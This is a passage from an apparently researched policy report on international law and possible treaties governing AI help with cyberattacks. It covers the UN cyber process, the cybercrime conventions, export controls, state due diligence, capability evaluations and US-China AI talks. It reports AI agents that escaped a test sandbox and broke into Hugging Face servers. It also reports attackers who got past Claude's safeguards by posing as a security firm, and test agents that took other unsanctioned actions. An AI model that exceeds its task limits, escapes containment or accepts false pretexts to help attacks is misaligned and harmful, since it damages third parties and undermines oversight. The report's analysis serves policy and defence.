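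UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, summarised the meeting in *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, which its staff prepared with AI tools and then checked. Speakers including France, Japan and Brazil described AI as a "force multiplier" that speeds up attacks, automates the search for flaws and helps attackers with few resources. There was also a request not to duplicate talks on AI governance elsewhere in the UN. That makes administrative sense, but it could mean that no forum addresses AI-enabled attacks if the AI forums assume that the cyber forum is dealing with them.

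The thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, and one, led by Australia and Egypt, will discuss emerging threats to critical infrastructure. The groups may make little progress. Global Partners Digital (2026), a policy organisation, warns that work will slow if members treat consensus as unanimity. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Russia and some other countries want any new rules to be binding, while most Western states, led by the United States, want them to be voluntary.

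Lack of expertise is also a problem. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) report in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* that governments blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part, with Russia objecting to 43 of them. Any one government can block an applicant without giving a reason. The blocked organisations include cybersecurity companies and universities, which would know more than most diplomats about what AI agents can do.

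### The cybercrime treaties

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 has about eighty parties, including the United States but not Russia or China. Article 6 requires parties to punish anyone who makes, sells or distributes a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking, intercepting data or disrupting computers. The person must intend the program to be used for such a crime. The article exempts authorised testing and the protection of computer systems, and parties may opt out of much of it.

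The word "primarily" was a compromise. Some negotiators wanted to cover only tools with no lawful use, but prosecutors could almost never have proved that a tool had none. Others wanted to cover every tool and rely on intent alone, which might have exposed honest suppliers to prosecution. According to the convention's explanatory report, the compromise will usually exclude dual-use devices. It will therefore usually exclude general-purpose AI models, but it will cover a version that a criminal has adapted for ransomware and put up for sale.

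The convention's separate rule on aiding and abetting covers all tools, including ordinary ones, but the helper must intend the crime. A developer that suspects some of its customers are thieves does not share their intent. The rule is much narrower than the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids assisting anyone "in any way" with activities the treaty prohibits.

Article 11 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, contains nearly the same offence. The convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and takes effect after forty states have ratified it. Any state may join, so the offence could be adopted by many states outside the Budapest Convention. But as CircleID notes, the treaty works through cooperation between governments, so it does little where officials protect the criminals.

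### Exports and the trade in hacking tools

About forty states coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2013 they added controls on systems that generate, command or deliver "intrusion software", and on the technology for developing it, but not on the software itself. The term means software specially designed or modified to evade a computer's defences and then extract data or take control.

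Security researchers objected strongly, because a researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed an export licence to explain it to that company. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people share to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. A ban on AI help with cyberattacks would need a similar exemption from the start.

Under the Wassenaar wording, a general-purpose model is not "specially designed" to deliver intrusion software, but an agent that a company has modified to break into computer systems might be. Open-weight models fall outside these controls either way, as they do the export rules on weapons technology. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each member decides which licences to grant. China and Israel are not members.

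Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with companies that sell spyware and hacking services. In April 2025 more than twenty states supported a voluntary code of practice, under which governments should control vendors and exports, supervise their own agencies' use of the tools, and favour responsible suppliers when they buy. A company that rents out an AI agent for breaking into networks looks much like the vendors these governments had in mind, but a company that sells a general chatbot does not, even if the chatbot is as good at finding security flaws.

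### A criminal abroad uses a company's model

Suppose a gang in one country uses a chatbot, run by a company in a second country, to attack a hospital in a third. The gang has committed crimes in its own country and in the hospital's, if both have ordinary hacking laws. If the gang's government knows about the attack and does nothing, it is ignoring the UN norm on territory and may also be breaking a binding duty.

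The company has probably committed no offence, because its model is not primarily a hacking tool and the company did not intend the attack. If the hospital's government then sends the company the account details and it keeps serving the gang, a prosecutor could argue that it is an accomplice. Some courts would still require proof that the company wanted the attack to happen and did not merely tolerate it.

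The second country has clearer duties once someone asks for help. If all three countries are parties to the Budapest Convention, the company's government must help preserve and hand over electronic evidence, subject to the usual grounds for refusal. Under the norms, it should also respond to requests to mitigate attacks from its territory on another state's critical infrastructure, which usually includes hospitals. If the company runs the agent on its own servers, the malicious commands may well come from that country, even though the person directing the agent is elsewhere. The government can ask the company to close the account within hours.

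The result would be different if the gang used an open-weight model. The gang would run its own copy at home, so the developer's government would have nothing to stop under the norm on territory, unless publishing the model was itself the harmful use of territory. No government appears to have argued that it was.

If the attacker works for a government, the attack is that government's own act. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by China had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against companies and government agencies. If China were shown to have directed the group, it would be responsible for any violation of international law in those attacks, though spying alone is not clearly a violation.

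### A company's agent attacks without orders

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, according to *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. International law did not require anyone to tell Australia sooner, because neither the cybercrime treaties nor the norms require a developer to report what its agent did abroad.

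The Medicare case is a better test of international law than the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States and their dispute is largely domestic.

Criminal law deals poorly with attacks that no person ordered. The hacking offences in the Budapest Convention require intent, and its rules on company liability require that a person committed the offence for the company's benefit. US computer fraud law also requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish it when an AI program causes the intrusion, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026). A US appeals court ruled in August 2026 on a case involving Perplexity's agents, but those agents were acting for human users. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) describes the same difficulty with Britain's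 main computer misuse offence.

The law professor Gabriel Weil says in Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face. The law treats an AI agent very differently, though victims can still try to sue the company for negligence. A foreign government suing in an American court would be seeking damages under American law and could not rely on any international rule.

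The home state's responsibility depends on who was running the AI agent, because attribution rules apply to people and institutions, not to software.

| Who runs the agent | Is the break-in the state's own act? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A company, for its own purposes | No | The state did not direct or control it |
| A company testing a model for a government | Only if the government instructed or controlled the operation | A contract alone is not enough |
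| A firm that the government has authorised to hack foreign criminals | Probably, at least within the programme | The firm acts on the government's behalf |
| A military cyber command | Yes | The command is part of the state |

The third row has a real example in a US memo, analysed by Just Security, that sets up a programme for private companies to run cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. The memo prohibits operations likely to kill or seriously injure people. If a company's agent strayed into a foreign ministry's systems, the US government would struggle to present the intrusion as a private act, though it could argue that the agent had exceeded the programme's limits.

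*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that it makes no difference which person or system in the military carried out an act, because the military is an organ of the state and its conduct is the state's conduct. That is correct, and the state is responsible even when its soldiers exceed or disobey orders. A state can also be at fault earlier, if it fails to ensure that a military AI system complies with the law when it develops or buys one, according to *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*.

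*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* claims that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend on identifiable human intent. That would be largely right for criminal law, but it is too strong for state responsibility. The Articles on State Responsibility contain no general requirement of intent. Whether intent is required depends on the particular rule of international law, and a state can fail to control a danger without intending any harm.

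### What the home state owes

If a private company's AI agent breaks into a foreign system, the best legal argument against the company's home state is due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not harm other states. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, citing every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts "contrary to the rights of other States". This obligation is broader than the UN norm, which covers only internationally wrongful acts, because a private act can damage another state's rights without being internationally wrongful.

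Governments disagree about whether this duty of due diligence applies in cyberspace. The Netherlands said in 2019 that it does, and several other European states agree. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific cyber rule. The United States, home to most leading AI developers, has not accepted such a rule either. EJIL: Talk!'s *A general obligation of due diligence in international law?* (2024) examines the claim that a general duty covers every kind of activity, and says this claim has influenced governments' positions on cyberspace.

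Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, describe the law as a patchwork of protective obligations instead of a single duty. On that approach, Australia could rely on the 1949 judgment, or on the duty to prevent serious harm across borders, which developed mainly for pollution, without proving that a special cyber rule exists. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care over agents developed and deployed on their territory, including when an agent malfunctions.

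Even if the duty exists, Australia would have trouble showing that the US breached it in the Medicare case. The US government had to know about the danger, and there is no public evidence that it knew about this intrusion while it was happening. The harm may also have been too small. The Tallinn Manual's version of the duty requires "serious adverse consequences" for the other state, and unauthorised access to some unpublished statistics probably falls short of that.

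The next case could be easier to argue, because by the autumn of 2026 several developers had admitted that agents under test had broken into outside systems, and a government could no longer claim not to know this could happen. The most important open question is whether such general knowledge is enough. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought that a state had to stop attacks it knew about but did not have to prevent future ones. Pollution law is stricter and requires states to assess risky activities before allowing them. It makes sense to treat testing an AI agent's hacking skills as such an activity, but the pollution rules concern physical damage, and no court has extended them to software.

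Due diligence requires a state to do only what it reasonably can, and the United States has considerable power over its AI developers. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak of the Carnegie Endowment, a US export-control directive in mid-2026 required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which in effect disabled them for all customers. A government able to do that could also require developers to test agents on isolated networks. Due diligence would require less of a poorer country whose start-up caused the same accident.

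Once a foreign government reports a live attack by a company's agent, the home state knows about the attack and can tell the company to switch the agent off. Refusing to do so would violate the duty on almost any version that its supporters accept. A government that rejects the duty would still be ignoring the UN norm if it refused, at least on the 2021 experts' reading. Before such a report, it is doubtful that the state has a binding obligation to prevent the attack. A treaty could create one by requiring each party to make its developers contain agents during tests and report any intrusion abroad, intended or not, within a fixed number of days.

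## Why is cyberattack assistance harder to ban?

A duty to contain AI agents during tests and report their intrusions would deal with accidents. A ban on helping people attack computers deliberately would go much further, and it faces objections that matter less for weapons. Critics can make the case against it in five steps:

1. Defenders need the same skills as attackers, so a rule that disarms one disarms the other.
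2. Authorised security testing looks like an attack.
3. Governments run offensive cyber operations themselves and won't renounce them.
4. Harm ranges from nuisance to disaster, with no natural threshold.
5. Attacks are so common that people would break the ban every day.

Tests of recent models and two real attacks provide much of the evidence on whether these steps hold.

### How fast hacking ability has grown

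The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long hacking tasks take human experts, then works out the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts this length at 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase each year. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, far exceeded that trend.

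AISI can't say precisely how much better, because both models completed nearly all of its longest tasks. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few experts have been timed on those six. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, so its results understate what the models can do.

The institute also builds simulated company networks to test whether a model can complete a whole attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished one 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and another that no model had completed before in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10. However, the networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with some access to them.

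On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, the first model it has placed at that level. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction. In testing, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers. Two days after the rating, OpenAI released the model broadly with stronger safeguards (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

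*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, is more reserved. It reports that Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra was also hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, scoring 52% against 51%. Finding flaws is enough for OpenAI's "Critical" rating, so the two assessments are compatible, but the rating does not mean that Astra can break into every target.

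### Two attacks by AI agents

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a group backed by China. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a few, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

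People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation, while Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The AI also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified affected organisations.

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. The models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the exercises. Agents that got stuck escaped their isolated test environment, shared what they found with one another and looked for answers on other companies' systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and copied part of it into a public dataset, according to OpenAI's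 *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, so the attack did not raise their scores. They continued because they mistakenly assumed the scoring software would also check how they had solved the exercises.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with help from its own AI tools and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July. OpenAI staff had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Five months before the attack, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found no reports of AI carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish in the real world.

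### Defenders need the same skills

Companies pay "penetration testers" to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. An AI system that automates this work helps companies fix their defences, but it also helps thieves get past them, as *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) points out. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software, as well as some they hadn't planted. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) goes further, claiming that refusals and access limits rely on assumptions about attackers that become less reliable as AI agents spread.

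Almost every organisation with a computer network benefits from finding the network's flaws before someone else does. Medicine has no close equivalent, since a doctor can treat nerve agent poisoning without knowing how to make the agent, and only a few laboratories need dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines.

Hacking ability is also difficult to remove from a model. AISI has suggested that it may be a by-product of general improvements in reasoning and programming, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026). Banning the capability itself could therefore mean banning good programming assistants, which companies have strong commercial reasons to build.

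Attackers and defenders use overlapping skills, but they don't benefit equally from AI help. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it immediately, whereas a defender has to write a fix, test it and get it installed everywhere. Small companies and public bodies such as water utilities often can't afford to do that, as an author writing for CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, notes. The overlap is a good argument against removing those skills from models, but it doesn't show that everyone should get unrestricted access at the same time.

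### Tests that look like attacks

A penetration tester and a criminal may send identical commands to the same server. Only the tester has the owner's permission, and a model can't determine this from the commands. The attackers in the 2025 campaign exploited this by telling Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm doing defensive testing.

Safeguards can also block defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July break-in, they gave commercial AI models large amounts of the attackers' code, and the companies' safeguards blocked the requests. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, but it advised other organisations to choose and check a model they can run themselves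 before they need one.

Developers can reduce this problem by checking who their customers are. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with defenders to get access later, and admitted that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. It is much easier to vet an established security firm than a hospital technician dealing with an attack at night, unless the hospital has registered beforehand. A strict ban would make it even harder to help in such cases.

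### Governments that hack

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that governments are unlikely to give up cyber operations, which are cheap, easy to deny and unusually useful to smaller powers. A government that did give them up would struggle to prove it. An exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, loses its value once its owner reveals the flaw, so no government will open its collection to inspectors.

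Ashley Deeks, a law professor, predicted something similar for military and intelligence uses of AI. Deeks (2023) argued that rules would develop slowly and among small groups of countries, as they had for cyber operations, unless an international crisis intervened. The UN's cyber norms, still voluntary after more than a decade, give her prediction some support.

But this is mainly an objection to a ban on state hacking. A treaty could require companies to guard against helping criminals and foreign hackers while letting governments keep their cyber commands. Each government would probably exempt work for its own agencies, so a spy service could use a domestic model, and the treaty would do little against state espionage. The treaty would still have applied to the 2025 campaign, in which the attackers used an American company's product.

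The CEPA author is sceptical even of this, arguing that criminals work from sanctuaries such as Russia and ignore AI safeguards just as they ignore cyber norms. Norms do depend on an attacker's cooperation, but a safeguard on a company's own servers works without it, at least until the attacker gets round the safeguard or downloads an open-weight model.

### Harm without a natural threshold

A stolen password might cost one person £50 or let someone shut down a port, whereas a nerve agent is dangerous in any quantity a weapon-maker would produce. Legislators have set damage thresholds, such as California's $1 billion, but a company deciding whether to answer a request can't know how much damage will follow.

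The right threshold also depends on what it is for. Experts who spoke to VOA about a planned US-China channel for reporting AI incidents suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought any unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to systems in either country could be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold makes sense for a phone call between governments but would be far too low for a ban with penalties.

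### Did the Hugging Face break-in cross the Beijing line?

Under the IDAIS Beijing statement, no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The July break-in was certainly autonomous, because OpenAI had told the agents to attack test software but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

The harm is less clear. After an autonomous AI agent breached its infrastructure, Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials, but it found no tampering with its public models or software and gave no estimate of the cost. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) has an automated label classifying the attack as direct harm to property, but almost any break-in would qualify on that basis. Judging by what the companies have disclosed, the losses probably do not count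 as "serious".

The statement, however, is about what a system is *able* to do. Agents that had gained administrator-level control of another company's servers could presumably have deleted or locked its data. On this reading, the main model had crossed the line before it attacked anyone, whatever the eventual cost. I think this reading fits the wording better. It is also very strict, and would probably rule out Astra too, which OpenAI says can exploit flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

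A regulator that judged by results would have to wait for the victim's accounts, and whether OpenAI had broken the rule would depend partly on luck and on how quickly Hugging Face noticed the attack. Judging by ability instead would require a reliable test. The simulated networks that AISI uses have no defenders, so a model's success there doesn't establish that it could cause serious losses at a well-run bank.

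The 2025 espionage campaign fits the rule even less well. It was deliberate, and the stolen information may have been valuable, but people made several decisions in each operation, so the attacks weren't fully autonomous. The rule needs rewriting because it misses a foreign government's spying but may cover a testing accident.

### A ban that people break every day

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an 87% annual rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations, but judges AI's contribution to such trends to be limited and secondary to other causes so far. Joshua Saxe goes further in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, arguing that AI has not increased attackers' already high level of success. He reasons that if a shortage of unknown flaws had been holding attackers back, break-ins would have visibly surged by now.

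The frequency of cybercrime is a weak objection to a cyber treaty. Bribery is also common, yet states find anti-corruption treaties useful because a state breaks one by failing to legislate or prosecute, not whenever an official takes a bribe. A cyber treaty could work the same way.

The objection is stronger against an absolute duty on developers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Additional filters should stop some of the rest, but a company with many millions of users would still break an absolute ban constantly. As with weapons advice, a treaty would need an accepted failure rate. Such a rate would be hard to defend for help with a nerve agent but is normal in computer security, where nobody expects perfect protection.

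### What the weapons conventions can offer

Supporters of a ban can reply that chemistry and biology also have good and bad uses, yet governments banned chemical and biological weapons. Under the general-purpose criterion in the conventions on those weapons, whether a material is banned depends on its intended purpose, and a treaty could apply the same test to exploits.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that dual use makes a ban impossible. It also partly answers an objection from NIPP, a US think tank, that AI is a general-purpose capability and doesn't suit arms control based on counting and capping weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention's central ban doesn't rely on counting, because even a small amount of nerve agent is illegal if someone intends it for war.

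Governments agree that attacking people with nerve gas is never acceptable, but they have no such agreement about breaking into computers. Most regard spying as normal, and many regard sabotage as lawful in some wars. Purpose is also harder to infer from code. Tonnes of anthrax are evidence of a weapons programme, whereas anyone can copy an exploit for free. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that cyberattackers need none of the controlled materials that biological or radiological weapons require.

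Another weakness of a rule based on hostile purpose is that it would probably have excused everyone involved in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was measuring its models' abilities to choose safeguards. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

A better test would be whether the owner of the attacked computer had agreed to the attack. A ban based on this test would cover the Hugging Face break-in and allow penetration testing. It could also require developers to check that customers control the systems they want to test. That might have hindered the espionage group, which only had to claim that it was a security firm.

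A consent rule doesn't help regulate research on software in general, because anyone can install a web browser on their own computer and look for flaws in it without permission. The important question is what they do with any flaws they find. A treaty could therefore require consent for work on other people's systems and require anyone who discovers a new flaw to report it promptly to the software's maker. Governments that keep flaws secret for their own spies would resist the reporting rule and would probably insist on an exemption.

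### Narrower lines

A narrower ban might avoid many of these problems. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each possible rule would have applied to the two attacks.

| Possible rule | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks on hospitals, power grids or nuclear command | No, judging by the kinds of target Anthropic named | No |
| No self-spreading code | No sign of any | Doubtful; the agents moved between systems, but apparently not as code that copied itself |
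| No fully autonomous attacks | No, because people made the main decisions | Yes |
| Agents stay offline during tests | No, because this was not a test | Yes |
| No release before defenders have had access | No, because it only delays release | No, because OpenAI never released the main model |

Governments should find a ban on AI help with attacks on protected targets the easiest to accept, since the UN norms already discourage damage to critical infrastructure. President Trump's AI advisers discussed in November 2026 how to encourage reporting of AI-enabled attacks in sectors such as banking, energy and emergency services, according to UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*. Nuclear command has the strongest case for complete protection, because a government that finds an intruder there might suspect preparations for a nuclear strike, even if the intruder only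 wanted information. Power grids are a harder case because armed forces regard some of them as wartime targets.

However, this rule leaves a large gap as a limit on AI assistance. Someone who asks for help with a flaw in a common operating system may not choose a hospital as a target until later. A developer can refuse requests that name a protected target, but the rule would mostly restrict the attackers themselves. It would also need an exception for hospitals testing their own networks.

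In 2017 a program called WannaCry copied itself from computer to computer and disrupted British hospitals that its makers had apparently not singled out. Another, NotPetya, hit Ukraine first and then spread to companies around the world. Governments have used self-spreading code too, but the risk of losing control of it gives them a reason to accept limits. Defenders seldom need to write new self-spreading programs, so a ban on helping people make them would hinder legitimate users much less than a general ban on hacking tools.

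The definition would still need care. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a faulty test, and that the package reached 15 systems. It spread through downloads, not by copying itself, so a rule limited to self-copying malware would not cover it.

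Anyone could evade a ban on fully autonomous attacks by having a person approve each operation. A ban could also affect defence, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre envisages AI agents that look for weaknesses and repel attacks in real time, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Limiting the ban to operations on other people's systems would solve that. The paper on military AI agents adds that a ban would not deter criminals or rogue states and might make defenders complacent. It is right about criminals, but the claim about complacency is speculative, and armies kept their gas masks after giving up chemical weapons.

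A rule about accidents would be harder to evade. Voluntary guidance that US agencies published on 16 October 2026 defines a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or adversary. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports this definition, which doesn't depend on financial loss and so would clearly cover the Hugging Face attack. Such incidents aren't rare in tests. Agents took unsanctioned action in ten of AISI's 122 runs, although the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, and it found no resulting harm.

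**Isolation during tests.** In October 2026, 499 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking developers to disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet by default. InfoCom reports that they also want an international body to set containment standards and a public record of failures. The demand is modest and closely matches the known accidents. Defenders would lose little, because they could still use the models after testing.

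In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos and gave selected organisations early access so they could find and repair flaws before others exploited them. Just Security argues that this kind of staged access suits cyber risks especially well, because someone who finds a flaw can repair it almost as readily as exploit it. A treaty could require similar early access for every model above a certain level of hacking ability.

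Defenders' head start might be short. By 30 April a second developer's model had scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos. Open-weight models trailed the leading ones by six to ten months on cyber tasks in 2025, and AISI has since measured a smaller gap, though not against Mythos. Defenders may also fail to use the time. Saxe describes security teams that know of far more problems than they can fix, and a list of new flaws won't help a water utility that hasn't repaired the old ones.

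Whoever chooses the first users would also gain considerable power. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases may strengthen a few companies and US agencies while leaving weak infrastructure unrepaired. The US restrictions on Anthropic's models in mid-2026 lasted only until the end of June, according to Lawfare, but a foreign bank that relied on Mythos for its defence would have lost it without any say. A treaty on staged access should therefore guarantee that defenders in every member state get access at the same time and that no government can withdraw it alone.

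## Which governments would agree, and could the United States and China?

The rules discussed so far would bind nobody until governments signed them. The United States and China matter most because companies there build most of the leading AI models. If either country stayed out, a treaty would miss many of the systems it was meant to cover. By late November 2026, the two countries' presidents had met three times that year, and AI had come up each time. In the published results of the September and November summits, neither government promised to stop AI systems from helping anyone make a weapon.

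### Why rivals might accept this limit first

Many proposed limits on AI would set one rival back more than the other. A cap on computing power, for example, would mostly slow whichever country was ahead. A ban on AI help with weapons of mass destruction is different because neither government benefits if terrorists obtain nerve agent, and an engineered epidemic could reach both countries wherever it began.

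The United States and China have already accepted the principle of banning help with weapons of mass destruction. The United States joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and China in 1984, and both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. In 2004 both voted in the Security Council for Resolution 1540, which obliges them to outlaw helping terrorists get such weapons. A new agreement on private actors would mostly extend to AI companies the rules that both countries already impose on chemists and equipment suppliers.

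American and Chinese police also cooperate on drug cases. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) records that their agencies have jointly solved several cases involving new synthetic drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and arrested dozens of suspects. Drug ingredients are not weapons, but drug and weapons cases can both involve a supplier in one country and a criminal in another, so that officials have to share names.

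Leaders of both countries have expressed concern about misuse of AI. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories said they were especially worried about AI risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. President Trump told the UN in 2025 that he wanted to use AI to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. President Xi told Trump in September 2026 that their countries should work together to prevent misuse and abuse of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*.

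In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that Washington should seek common ground with China on keeping AI from helping "bad actors" obtain biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They point out that an attack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would hurt the world economy. The cyber part of their proposal is harder to agree on, though, because both governments run hacking operations, while neither admits to having a biological or chemical weapons programme.

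The last argument is that a ban would cost companies little. This is true of chatbots that run on a company's own servers, because no company earns much from selling advice on nerve agents, and the main American developers already train their models to refuse such questions.

Chinese developers have relied more on open-weight models than the leading American developers have. A rule that required testing these models with their refusals removed might stop some releases altogether. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, would then have to change how it does business, while a company that never releases its model weights could carry on much as before. The Chinese government could reasonably see such a rule as aimed at Chinese companies.

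### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, made the year's clearest statement in favour of something like a ban after Trump's visit to Beijing in May. According to Kommersant, he said the two countries would work out a protocol on good practice to prevent non-state actors from taking advantage of AI models. This is close to what the Seoul ministers had in mind two years earlier, but Bessent named no weapons. China's foreign ministry soon confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026).

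When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced that they would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and open a communication channel for AI incidents. They did not announce Bessent's protocol. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese foreign ministry's list give nearly the same account of the two agreements.

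*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows two differences between the American and Chinese texts. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese expected it "in" November. The Americans also wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese wrote "AI". The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term, but China's foreign ministry would say only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. A treaty would need to settle the term, because "super intelligence" could mean all AI or only systems far more capable than people.

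Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be to warrant using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

Expectations for the November summit in Shenzhen were higher. In October, unnamed sources told reporters that cooperation on AI might be one of its results (The Star, *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Three people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that other talks would deal with misuse of AI, that the alert channel was not yet working, and that officials had so far relied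 mostly on direct contact (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

After the summit on 19 November, Bessent emphasised an AI agreement on a different subject. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement does not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

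It also isn't entirely new. When President Biden and Xi met in November 2024, they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in their written accounts of the meeting. Bessent's version covers more kinds of military action, but he is the only source for it.

| Date in 2026 | Statement or text | What it covers | AI help with weapons? |
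|---|---|---|---|
| May | Bessent, speaking to journalists | A protocol to keep AI models from non-state actors | Implied, but no weapon named |
| 25–26 September | White House and Chinese summit texts | A dialogue on risks and benefits; an incident channel | Not mentioned |
| 10 November | Bessent's prepared speech | Exchanging test methods; human judgment; the alert channel | Not mentioned in Reuters' report |
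| 19 November | Joint declaration by China, Russia and the United States | Nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons, among other subjects | No mention of AI at all |
| 20 November | Bessent, on television | Human involvement in military decisions | Not mentioned in Reuters' report |

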